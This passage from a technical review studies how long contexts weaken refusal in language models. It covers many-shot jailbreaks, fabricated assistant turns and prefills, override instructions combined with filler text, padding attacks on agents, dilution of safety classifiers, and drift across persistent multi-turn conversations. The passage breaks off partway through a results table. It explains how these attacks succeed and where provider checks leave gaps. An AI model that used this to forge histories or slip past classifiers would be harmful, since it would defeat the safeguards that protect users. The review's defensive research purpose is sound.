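where *u* is a fitted number that allows for some examples being more informative than others. (Arora and colleagues call it *K*, the letter that Anil and colleagues use for the floor of the power law.) The evidence per example is *u* log(*p*₁/*p*₀), which takes the place of *d*. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, which is never true of a real prompt, although curves fitted to averages commonly make a similar simplification.

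They began with artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text drawn equally from five artificial sources. The fitted starting weights were roughly equal. This is a useful check because parameters that merely fit the curve would not necessarily match the true shares.

The team then fine-tuned the models to favour one of the five sources, as a simplified version of safety training. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the starting weight shifted abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Smaller amounts changed the starting weights strongly but had little effect on what the models had learned about each source, so examples could still bring the suppressed sources back. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts instead lowered the models' probabilities for text from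 every source, including the favoured one, and made all the curves fit less well. So training does not always change only the starting weight, even in this artificial setting.

Arora and colleagues also fitted seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on two reasoning tests, three personality questionnaires and a set of harmful requests. They compared the Bayesian curve with the power law and with two curves that level off at both ends. The figures below give the typical error as a percentage of the average probability:

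| Curve | Artificial data, fitted to all points | Artificial data, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian curve has a clear advantage only in the middle column, which measures how well each curve predicts long histories from short ones. Such predictions could give developers early warning of a failure. However, this was a simplified version in which several parameters shared a value. The full Bayesian formula had an error of 18.2% on the same task, the highest of any curve, so some of the advantage may come from having fewer parameters to overfit. On the real models, most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant.

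The closest test of safety training compared the base model of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct model, which Meta made by training the base model further. The Instruct model had lower starting weights for harmful answers and for the three unpleasant personalities. But as examples accumulated, the fitted weight of the unwanted behaviour approached 100% in both models. Arora and colleagues conclude that the further training made the behaviour less likely without making it harder to learn from examples, perhaps because developers use much less computation for this stage than for the original training.

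Part of this conclusion follows from the formula itself. Whenever *w* is above zero and *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀, a condition that the researchers imposed on the fit, the weight must eventually reach 100%. The data show only that it did so within the lengths tested. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but do not prove it, because other curves fit equally well.

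The simple sum also does not fit some of the data. On a yes-or-no question, once the ill-behaved component dominates, the formula implies that the NLL of the harmful answer falls exponentially with the number of examples. On a log-log plot, that curve bends downward ever more steeply, but Anil and colleagues found roughly straight lines. Real models seem to gain less from later examples than from earlier ones.

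Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, correct for this by letting the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples:

$$
\text{log-odds}(n, m) = b + g\,n^{r} + s\,m .
$$

Here *b* is the starting log-odds, *g* sets the strength of the examples, and *r* is less than 1. (Bigelow and colleagues write *r* as 1 − α, but their α is not the power-law exponent.) The last term represents activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector of strength *m* to the model's internal activations to push it towards some behaviour. *s* is the effect per unit of strength.

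Slower growth makes lowering the starting weight more effective. With *r* = 1, doubling the starting log-odds doubles the number of examples needed, but with *r* = 0.5 it quadruples that number. If a starting weight of one in a million took 28 examples to overcome, one in a trillion would take 112 with *r* = 0.5, compared with 55 with *r* = 1. Safety training that only lowers the starting weight therefore works better than the simple sum suggests, though enough examples still overcome it.

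Steering tests the formula more strongly than curve-fitting alone, because the researchers could change the starting point and see whether the curve moved as the formula predicts. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no examples of five personalities, such as psychopathy and moral nihilism, at various steering strengths. Positive steering shifted the whole curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering towards more. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The formula also predicted the number of examples at which the model would switch, with a correlation of 0.97.

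A small change in the number of examples or in steering can therefore change behaviour suddenly, and a developer might be able to calculate in advance where this will happen. The evidence is still narrow. The formula describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and the personality tests allow only two responses. The formula didn't hold for very strong steering, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini.

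### An objection from coin tosses

There is a more direct test of whether language models follow Bayes' rule. Suppose a model has read 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives heads a 30% probability on the next toss. It then generates 25 more tosses, reads them, and predicts again. A Bayesian learner's prediction may change in any single run, but over many runs it must average 30%, because the tosses it generated contain no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

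Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran this test on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the models generated 25 coin tosses after reading 50, most passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, failures became more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a version in words, about patients with a symptom and a disease. As the models read more data, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

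That conclusion seems right for exact Bayesian learning, at least for the models tested. But the account of jailbreaking requires only that examples shift the log-odds by amounts that roughly add up, and a model could do this while failing the martingale test. The tests also used small artificial datasets in which order carries no information. A shuffled set of jailbreak examples is similar in that respect, but order matters in an ordinary conversation, and a good Bayesian learner would take it into account.

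The failures are more worrying when the model wrote part of the history. In an exactly Bayesian mixture, the model's own answers would leave the weight of the ill-behaved component unchanged on average, so any systematic drift would have to come from the user's turns. If a model's predictions shift on average after it reads its own output, its own answers can cause drift too. Failures were also more common in the longer runs, which most resemble a long conversation.

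### A sum or an average?

If examples do accumulate like evidence, ordinary parts of the network must produce the effect, because language models aren't explicitly designed to apply Bayes' rule. Anil and colleagues consider one candidate, the induction head, in the appendix to their paper. Attention heads are parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and induction heads are attention heads that use this information to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next.

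Anil and colleagues extend this to whole examples with a simplified three-stage network. Early layers gather the information from each example onto its last token. In a middle layer, one head attends equally to all these tokens and averages the information they hold. Later layers combine the average with the final question to produce the answer.

The mathematics explains where the 1/*n* decline comes from. Call the long-run average of the examples' information *v̄*. After *n* examples, the head's output differs from *v̄* by a random amount of about 1/√*n*. These errors go in both directions and cancel out over many prompts. What remains is a smaller effect due to the curvature of the later layers' response, much as the average of the squares of several numbers differs from the square of their average. If *f* is the success rate that the later layers produce from a given input, the expected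 success rate is

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{success}(n)] \approx f(\bar v) + \frac{c}{n} ,
$$

where *c* depends on how much the examples vary and how sharply *f* curves.

The simple Bayesian formula sums the evidence, so the hundredth example adds as much as the first, and the total has no limit. In the averaging network, the hundredth example moves the average by only about 1%, and success approaches the fixed level *f*(*v̄*). Safety training could in principle keep that level low by teaching the later layers to refuse even when the average example shows full compliance. Such a model could be safe at every context length and still learn from examples.

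The existing evidence doesn't favour this simple version. The simple version gives an exponent of 1 for every model, but in Anil and colleagues' jailbreak experiments larger models had larger exponents. Anil and colleagues left testing the mechanism to future work. Arora and colleagues argue that the simplified network can't be the real mechanism, because curves that level off at both ends fit real models better than a plain power law. That conclusion is too strong, since the errors were about 16% for those curves and 17% for the power law, and most of the differences weren't significant. Real networks may also combine the two processes, with many heads that each average over some of the examples.

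### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the drift they measured in the activations of two small models as harmful examples accumulated. They argue that reading the examples shifts the activations as if the model had been fine-tuned on them. In ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers, each example changes the model's weights slightly to make its answer more likely. Reading the examples leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect disappears when the context is removed.

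They support this in two steps. For a single block of the network, they use an earlier result showing that a small change to the block's weights can replace each piece of context and give the same output. But the change depends on the request at the end of the context, so each request gets different weights, whereas fine-tuning produces one set that the model uses for every request. Almost any effect of the context on the output could be expressed as such a change, whether or not it resembled training on harmful answers.

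Their other step concerns the activations. Let *Z*<sub>0</sub> be the activation for the request alone, *G*<sub>i</sub> the direction in which training on example *i* would move it, and η the size of the training step. Chen and colleagues then write the activation after *n* examples as

$$
Z_n \approx Z_0 + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i .
$$

This first-order approximation requires small steps because it treats the response to training as linear and drops terms that grow with the square of the step. Those terms may matter most in the cases that need explaining, where a history has turned a refusal into compliance.

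Another problem is that the derivation defines the activation after the examples as the one that a training step would produce. The formula therefore shows what a small step of fine-tuning would do, and the derivation assumes that reading the examples does the same. The formula also divides by *n*, so it averages the examples' effects. If η stays fixed, 100 similar examples cause no more drift than one. For the drift to grow with the number of shots, η has to grow too, which makes the approximation worse as the attack gets stronger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the network's design and safety training.

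The measured drift can't fill this gap. An activation in these models consists of thousands of numbers, but Chen and colleagues mapped only two dimensions. They chose these by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to prompts with no history. Two activations could lie at the same place on the map and differ greatly in the other dimensions. The movement could also come partly from the length or format of the context. As a control, researchers could put the same request after 16 harmless examples and measure how far its activation moves.

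Even a drift caused entirely by the harmful content would fit the Bayesian account equally well. Bigelow and colleagues' steering results suggest that moving the activations along a suitable direction changes the log-odds roughly in proportion, so accumulating evidence should look like a steady drift. In their simplest form, both accounts add up separate contributions, so order should make no difference. But the defence that Chen and colleagues built on their theory, a single example of refusal, works far better at the end of the context than at the start.

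Researchers could test the fine-tuning account directly by training a copy of the model on the same examples and giving it the request with no history. If the account is right, the copy's activations should match those of the original model with the examples in its context, in all dimensions and not just two. The two models should also respond similarly to requests unrelated to the examples, because harmful fine-tuning can spread to other topics, and if examples in the context act as temporary fine-tuning, their effect should spread too.

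## When length alone changes behaviour

A history of several hundred examples is also very long, and length alone might weaken refusal. Researchers can separate the effect of length from the effect of the examples by keeping the length fixed and replacing the examples of harmful compliance with other text, such as essays or nonsense. The results differ between models, and the same kind of filler can weaken refusal in one experiment and strengthen it in another.

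There are three main explanations for why a long history changes what a model does. One is in-context learning from the examples of compliance. Another is dilution: as the context grows, the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model reads, so the signs of harm in it carry less weight. The remaining one is unfamiliar length. If a model trained mostly on short texts, it may become unreliable at lengths it has rarely met. For filler of a fixed length, the explanations predict different things:

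| Explanation | Filler made of harmful examples | Harmless or meaningless filler |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Refusal weakens | Little change |
| Dilution | Little change, because the filler is itself full of signs of harm | Refusal weakens |
| Unfamiliar length | Refusal changes, in either direction | The same change as with harmful filler |

If unfamiliar length causes the change in behaviour, the model should also get worse at harmless tasks of the same length, although more than one explanation can be true of the same model.

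### Filling a prompt with harmless text

Kim and colleagues compared the most kinds of filler text. They took 50 harmful requests that models reliably refused when asked alone, and placed up to about 128,000 tokens of filler in front of them. The filler was harmful questions with answers, harmless questions with answers, a mixture of the two, one example repeated many times, essays, or meaningless "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. They tested six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that context length matters more than content.

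In most of the runs, the prompt began with an instruction that the model's safety rules no longer applied, so this conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction to be helpful, with harmful examples as the filler, the models refused almost everything up to 64,000 tokens, where the highest attack success rate was 10%. At 128,000 tokens, the rate rose to 92% for Qwen2.5-7B and 78% for Llama-3.1-70B, but stayed between 0% and 22% for the other four. The researchers tested the harmless filler only with the instruction that overrides the safety rules. The experiments therefore show that harmless text can make such an instruction more effective, but not that it can undo refusal by itself.

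Even with the override instruction, length is a poor guide to what happens. Llama-3.1-70B complied with about 3% of the requests when there was no filler. With filler, its attack success rates were:

| Approximate length in tokens | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Essays | Meaningless prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | 90% | 21% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 57% | 86% | 48% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 45% | 91% | 56% |
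| 16,000 | 1% | 33% | 79% | 45% |
| 32,000 | 4% | 1% | 47% | 28% |
| 64,000 | 4% | 0% | 17% | 29% |
| 128,000 | 85% | 33% | 15% | 95% |

At the full length, the success rate ranges from 15% to 95% depending on the filler, so content matters too. Refusal also doesn't weaken steadily as the context grows. Essays worked best at about 8,000 tokens, and harmless examples worked best when there were only a few. A single harmless example raised the success rate from 3% to 83%, and length can hardly explain that increase because the example was only about 250 tokens long.

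Between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, harmless filler did far more damage than harmful examples, as the dilution explanation predicts. Llama 3.1's training may also explain the difference. Meta trained it to resist many-shot jailbreaking, and harmful examples may have triggered that resistance when harmless ones did not. Testing the base version, which lacks that training, might help to decide between the two explanations. Kim and colleagues did this with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Its base version was vulnerable to harmful examples and largely unaffected by harmless ones, while the reverse was true of the trained version.

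The decline in longer contexts could also come from dilution, here of the override instruction, which appears at the start and is a tiny part of the text by 64,000 tokens. This would explain why the same amount of filler did so little with an ordinary instruction, which had no override to dilute. The sudden rise at 128,000 tokens looks more like an effect of unfamiliar length, because these models' context windows end at about that point. But essays of the same length produced no such rise, so length can't be the whole cause there either.

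Kim and colleagues' best evidence for the effect of length comes from varying the number of harmful examples while holding the total size of the context constant. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88% of requests after 128 long examples, 85% after 512 medium ones and 80% after 2,048 short ones, so a sixteenfold increase in the number of examples hardly changed the rate. At about 8,000 tokens, however, the results varied far more. The success rate was 6% with eight long examples, 2% with 32 medium ones and 68% with 128 short ones. In-context learning explains the last figure better than length does. Unlike the original many-shot study, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics, perhaps because they took their examples from public collections while the earlier team generated new ones.

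Kim and colleagues also found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, the NLL of harmful answers fell steadily as examples accumulated, even though the attack success rate stayed close to zero for most of the range. They point out that NLL tends to fall in any long context, since more text makes the next words easier to predict. If so, some of the power-law decline that Anil and colleagues measured may have come from length and not from the model becoming more likely to comply. Measuring the NLL of a refusal in the same contexts would help to separate the two effects, because a general effect of length should lower the NLL of refusals as well.

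### When harmless text makes a model safer

In Dai and Patel's experiments, adding harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B safer even though it lengthened the context. Kim and colleagues' results for the same model seem to contradict this, but the two setups differed. Dai and Patel's contexts already contained harmful examples, which the harmless ones could dilute, and all the examples were presented as earlier turns of a conversation. Kim and colleagues labelled the speakers in plain text and put the override instruction first. Diluting a context with harmless text can evidently make a model safer or less safe, depending on whether it reduces the influence of a harmful request, a harmful instruction or a set of harmful examples.

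The same filler can also affect a model differently before and after a single stage of training. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from different stages of training. After the stage in which the model learned to imitate good answers, harmless examples increased its compliance with harmful requests, as if they had taught it to be generally cooperative. This effect disappeared after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

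A control experiment gives better evidence on how harmless filler affects large recent models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests, word for word, inside long texts and asked the model a neutral question about the contents. Across 15 models, the average share of safe responses was 100% with no added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. More than half of the drop at 64,000 tokens came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

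So length alone, up to 64,000 tokens, has little effect on most of these models when the harmful request is explicit and there is no instruction to ignore safety rules. Partial compliance may be more common than the reported figures indicate, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the request. The test also stops at 64,000 tokens, a length at which Kim and colleagues' models still refused when given an ordinary instruction, so it does not cover most of today's million-token window.

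### Agents that refuse less, or can do less

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or email. Its context can grow quickly, because the results of each step become part of the history. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested four agents on AgentHarm, a set of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools, after adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that the agents could do it without padding. In the main runs, the padding consisted of random tokens placed after the task:

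| Model | Stated window in tokens | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable, but tested only to 10,000 tokens |

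The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes it as half the original level, which would be about 40%. Either would be a large drop.

Random tokens contain no examples of compliance, so in-context learning can't easily explain these changes. Dilution could explain Grok 4 Fast's fall but not GPT-4.1-nano's rise. Unfamiliar length is consistent with both, and with the decline on harmless tasks. But it is consistent with almost any result, so it does little to help a developer predict what a particular model will do.

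A lower score on harmful tasks can reflect lost ability rather than greater safety, so it needs to be read alongside the score on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. Its score on harmless tasks halved, and the share of harmful tasks it didn't refuse fell from about 95% to 60%. Multiplying the proportions that remained gives 0.5 × 0.6/0.95, or about 0.32, so lost ability and extra refusals together roughly account for the whole fall, with lost ability contributing more. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, in which case those refusals are also a symptom of confusion.

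Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused less often, but it didn't complete more harmful tasks because by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless ones. This protection is unreliable because developers are working to make agents more capable in long contexts. If they restored the agent's ability without restoring its refusals, it would become more dangerous.

Agents can also do harm before they refuse, which a refusal rate does not show. Some refusals came only after one or more tool calls, and longer padding increased the proportion of these late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. For example, an agent might search for information about a victim and then refuse to send the threatening message. Hadeliya and colleagues still count this as a refusal, although their scoring gives partial credit for the completed steps.

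The position and type of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the padding came before the task, which keeps the task close to the point where the agent begins to act. GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks with fiction as padding than with random tokens, and did worst with descriptions of other tasks. Length alone would not produce these differences. The researchers used the models through commercial services, whose own safety filters may have caused some of the refusals.

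### How much length does by itself

Ordinary tasks show the effect of unfamiliar length more clearly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the facts of a problem and the question. They first checked whether models could still find the facts. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited the whole problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy on those multiple-choice problems was 24% lower than in short contexts.

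Du and colleagues then replaced the filler with blank spaces, and finally masked it so that the model could not attend to it at all. The masked version contained the same readable text as the short problem, but the facts and the question were much further apart. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell from 86% to 67% on school mathematics and from 57% to 7% on programming. Neither a learned pattern nor dilution can explain the drop, because the model had nothing else to read. They attribute it to a bias towards the positions that were common in training.

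Distance between the facts and the question explains only part of the loss in accuracy. In tests that put blank spaces before both and kept them side by side, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B. Larger commercial models usually lost less. GPT-4o, for instance, lost 7 points on school mathematics with 30,000 blank spaces, and nothing on a simple addition task.

This shows that length alone can damage competence, but not that it damages refusal. Recognising an explicit harmful request may be easier than solving a programming problem, and Fu and colleagues' control suggests that models can usually still recognise such requests in much longer contexts. Researchers could apply the masking test to harmful requests. If a model normally refused a request but answered it after 30,000 masked tokens, unfamiliar positions would be the only plausible cause.

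### Dilution in safety classifiers

The strongest evidence for dilution comes from safety classifiers, which are separate programs that label a model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately, on passages with known labels embedded in harmless Wikipedia text. As the inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, most of the classifiers drifted towards labelling everything safe. Across all 15, the share of unsafe passages they caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe inputs they correctly passed fell by only one point.

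The loss varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from catching 84% of the unsafe passages to 69%, while WildGuard-7B went from 86% to almost none. Part of WildGuard's drop occurred because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length didn't follow the required format, and the researchers counted these as errors.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen, Wu and Hu also tested equally long inputs made entirely of copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85% to 68% on these inputs, compared with 76% to 25% on inputs with harmless filler. Length alone therefore seems to account for about a third of the 51-point drop, and dilution for most of the rest. This split is approximate because repetition gives a classifier many chances to detect the same passage, which could hide some of the effect of length.

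A test at fixed length suggests the same thing. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked three open models to pick out the harmful sentences from a numbered list. With the list held at a set length, between 600 and 6,000 tokens, the models found a larger proportion of the harmful sentences as the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%. They found a smaller proportion when the researchers added harmless sentences. Unfamiliar length can't explain the first result, because the length didn't change.

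Chen, Wu and Hu looked for the cause inside six of their classifiers. As the input grew from 250 to 32,000 words, the final token's attention to the unsafe passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level, and the classifiers' preference for the label "unsafe" over "safe" shrank. Neither happened when copies of the unsafe passage filled the input. A few attention heads accounted for much of the classifiers' ability to detect unsafe text, but multiplying these heads' attention to the passage by eight raised detection by only 6 points. Weaker attention in those heads probably explains some of the loss in detection, while much of it arises elsewhere.

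The effect also appears with filler other than Wikipedia text. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the six classifiers lost 41 points when the filler was real chat conversations, 35 when it was computer code and 33 when it was Chinese text. This matters to anyone who uses a classifier to monitor long conversations. It also matters for research, because a judge that reads the whole history might miss a harmful answer at the end. Hadeliya and colleagues avoided this by having their judges ignore the padding.

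Dilution may not weaken refusal in chat models to the same degree. A classifier in these tests has to find an unsafe passage anywhere in the input, whereas a chat model usually receives the harmful request last, in a clearly marked turn. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) provides some evidence of a similar process inside a chat model. In Qwen3-14B, an internal refusal signal weakened on harmful requests as the reasoning text grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, but changed little on harmless ones. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that enough of the signal remains for most large models to refuse an explicit harmful request, at least up to 64,000 tokens.

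### Checking a long text in pieces

If dilution is the main problem, a classifier should do better when it reads a text in pieces, because an unsafe passage makes up more of a short piece. Chen, Wu and Hu split each input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on its length, and treated the whole input as unsafe if the classifier judged any piece unsafe. This raised the average score of the six classifiers by 22 points across five sets of tests. Most of the gain came from classifiers that had done badly on long texts, while PolyGuard-7B, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing.

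The method also worked on many-shot jailbreaks. The six classifiers originally caught 74% of these on average and caught all of them after the change, which makes sense because each harmful example is plainly visible in its own piece. A classifier built on a language model can itself pick up a pattern from the text it is supposed to judge. This happened to YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which had caught only 11% because the examples disrupted its output format and made 88% of its answers unreadable.

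More pieces also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of safe pieces, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag a safe text of *N* pieces with probability

$$
1 - (1-f)^N .
$$

A text of 32,000 words contains about 64 pieces of 512 words. Even if *f*, the share of safe pieces wrongly flagged, were 1%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 47% of safe texts of that length if errors were independent, which is unlikely in real text. In the researchers' main test, the benefit outweighed the false alarms. The F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 65 to 82. The many-shot test contained only attacks, so its perfect result does not measure false alarms.

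Checking every piece takes more computation. Chen, Wu and Hu's alternative sharpens the attention of the heads that specialise in finding unsafe text, so that they concentrate on fewer tokens. This improved the average score by 13 points with little extra computation, but it requires access to the classifier's internal workings. Neither method requires further training.

Checking a text in pieces can miss harm that appears only when the pieces are combined. Fu and colleagues found that models which refuse an explicit harmful request are much less likely to refuse when they have to infer the same aim from information scattered through a text. A classifier that sees one piece at a time may have even less information, because no single piece has to state the aim. Chen, Wu and Hu's procedure first checks the whole text and keeps an "unsafe" verdict, but dilution weakens that check.

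## Fabricated histories and histories that build up turn by turn

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the whole history, including the model's supposed answers. In an ordinary conversation, the model writes its own answers, and both its refusals and its mistakes stay in the context. Both kinds of history can be a problem, because a model treats invented answers much like its own, and one unsafe answer of its own can make the next more likely.

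### The same text, whoever wrote it

Suppose a developer saves a conversation containing 20 answers from a model, and someone else types out an identical conversation by hand. After the software adds the role markers, both contexts contain the same tokens, so any given reply from the model has the same probability in both. Training can't change this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two.

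An invented answer is rarely what the model would have written, so an unlikely answer is a reason to suspect fabrication, though not proof of it. A safety-trained model gives a very low probability to text in which the assistant helps with a crime, and training could in principle teach it to distrust such a turn. But unlikely answers also appear in legitimate histories. A developer may have switched models partway through, corrected an answer by hand or written sample answers to show a preferred style. The model may also have written the unlikely answer itself, because the software usually picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities.

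Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, who found that fabricated dialogue can raise attack success, put the underlying point formally. If *H* and *H*′ are different histories and *x* is the latest request, then

$$
\pi(\cdot \mid H, x) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid H', x),
$$

so the same request has a different distribution of answers after each history. This is not surprising, since a model that ignored the history couldn't answer a follow-up question such as "What about the other one?" The inequality also leaves open which history is more dangerous. To compare them, let *r*(*H*, *x*) be the probability that the model answers *x* harmfully after *H*. A test that sends requests alone measures *r*(∅, *x*), where ∅ is the empty history. A dangerous history is one that raises *r* well above this value.

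### Why a false assistant turn carries extra weight

Ackerman and Panickssery explain that a model learns to treat system text as authoritative, and its training never includes a system instruction to do something bad. The assistant turns in its training data also usually follow the rules, so the model gets little practice at continuing safely after one that broke them.

Suppose a model is a mixture of a well-behaved component, which helps with a harmful request one time in 1,000, and an ill-behaved component, which does so half the time. A single helpful answer in an assistant turn then multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by 500. If the same answer appears in a user's message, for example to ask whether it is accurate, it is about equally likely under both components and hardly changes the odds. The large shift would be justified if the model had written the answer in the assistant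 turn. An answer that someone else wrote and placed there shifts the odds just as much, even though it is no evidence of how the model behaves.

The evidence is mixed on how much of this weight comes from the role markers themselves. Ackerman and Panickssery found that many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B were weaker when the fabricated turns couldn't carry genuine markers. Removing such markers from users' input relies on this effect. On Claude 2.0, however, unusual labels seemed to help the attacker. A genuine marker may make a false turn more convincing, but a long enough pattern can apparently work without one.

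### Who can write the assistant's turns

Anil and colleagues ran their 2024 many-shot attacks through an application programming interface (API), which developers' programs use to send requests to a model. The consumer apps didn't accept invented turns. Their users could still write a made-up conversation inside a message, but the software would mark all of it as the user's text.

API callers can write the assistant's earlier turns, including answers Claude never gave. Anthropic allows this for all its current models but has withdrawn a related option, called a prefill, in which the caller writes the opening words of Claude's next answer. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept prefills, but later ones return an error.

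OpenAI's rules are similar. Its developer reference page *Items* describes messages with the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". But callers can add up to 20 items at a time to a conversation stored on OpenAI's servers, including assistant messages they wrote themselves, so the model may not have written the assistant's side of a stored conversation.

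Providers do check one part of the history, the model's reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the API returns it to the developer in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block of Claude's reasoning carries a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text, which the developer must send back unchanged. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, also offers Claude, and its *Thinking encryption* says the signature is used to verify that Claude generated the block.

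In autumn 2026, Anthropic extended the check to the text around the reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a reasoning block have changed since Claude produced it, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. On four other recent models, the check applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. A developer who needs to edit the history can choose to have the affected blocks removed, but Claude then answers without that reasoning.

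Anthropic introduced this check to stop other developers from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it, which is known as distillation. The check wasn't designed to stop fabricated histories and covers them only in part. It protects the text before a reasoning block, but an assistant turn can omit that block. Anthropic's guide to the feature, *Preserved thinking*, even lets developers add an answer from another company's model as ordinary text at the end of a conversation. Google's checks are also partial. Its *Thought signatures* requires Gemini 3's signatures on the model's current tool requests, but doesn't strictly enforce them on text answers or check earlier turns.

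Providers could probably extend signatures to ordinary answers. This would inconvenience developers who supply sample answers, shorten old turns or move conversations between models, unless unsigned turns had a separate role. A signature would also show only that the model wrote an answer, not that the answer was safe, so a history built up turn by turn would pass the check even if it contained harmful answers.

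### When the model's own answers become evidence

A user who can't write the assistant's turns can still influence them through conversation, and the model's answers then become part of the evidence for its next one. Take a mixture in which the well-behaved component gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time and the ill-behaved component does so 50% of the time. The ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 5%. To isolate the effect of the model's own answers, assume also that the user's messages carry no evidence. Bayes' rule then gives:

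| Answers so far | Weight of the ill-behaved component | Chance that the next answer is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.5% |
| One refusal | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| One unsafe answer | 72% | 37% |
| Two unsafe answers | 99% | 50% |

An unsafe first answer makes an unsafe second answer about ten times as likely, while a refusal reduces the chance by a third. Because refusals are much more common here, the two effects cancel out exactly, and the average chance of an unsafe second answer across all conversations is still 3.5%.

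This is the martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested with coin tosses. If average safety falls, either the user's messages are making harmful answers more likely, or the model is departing from Bayes' rule when it reads its own output, as models often did in those tests.

### Fifty-one answers to a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how safety changes when a user keeps pursuing the same harmful aim. They tested three open models, with 3 to 26 billion parameters, on two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, instructed to keep pursuing the original aim. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

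The researchers count depth in messages from both sides. The opening request is depth 0 and the first answer is depth 1, so depth 11 is the model's sixth answer and depth 101 its fifty-first. They report the share of answers at each depth that the classifier labelled safe:

| Model and topic | First answer | Depth 11 (sixth answer) | Depth 101 (fifty-first answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
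| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
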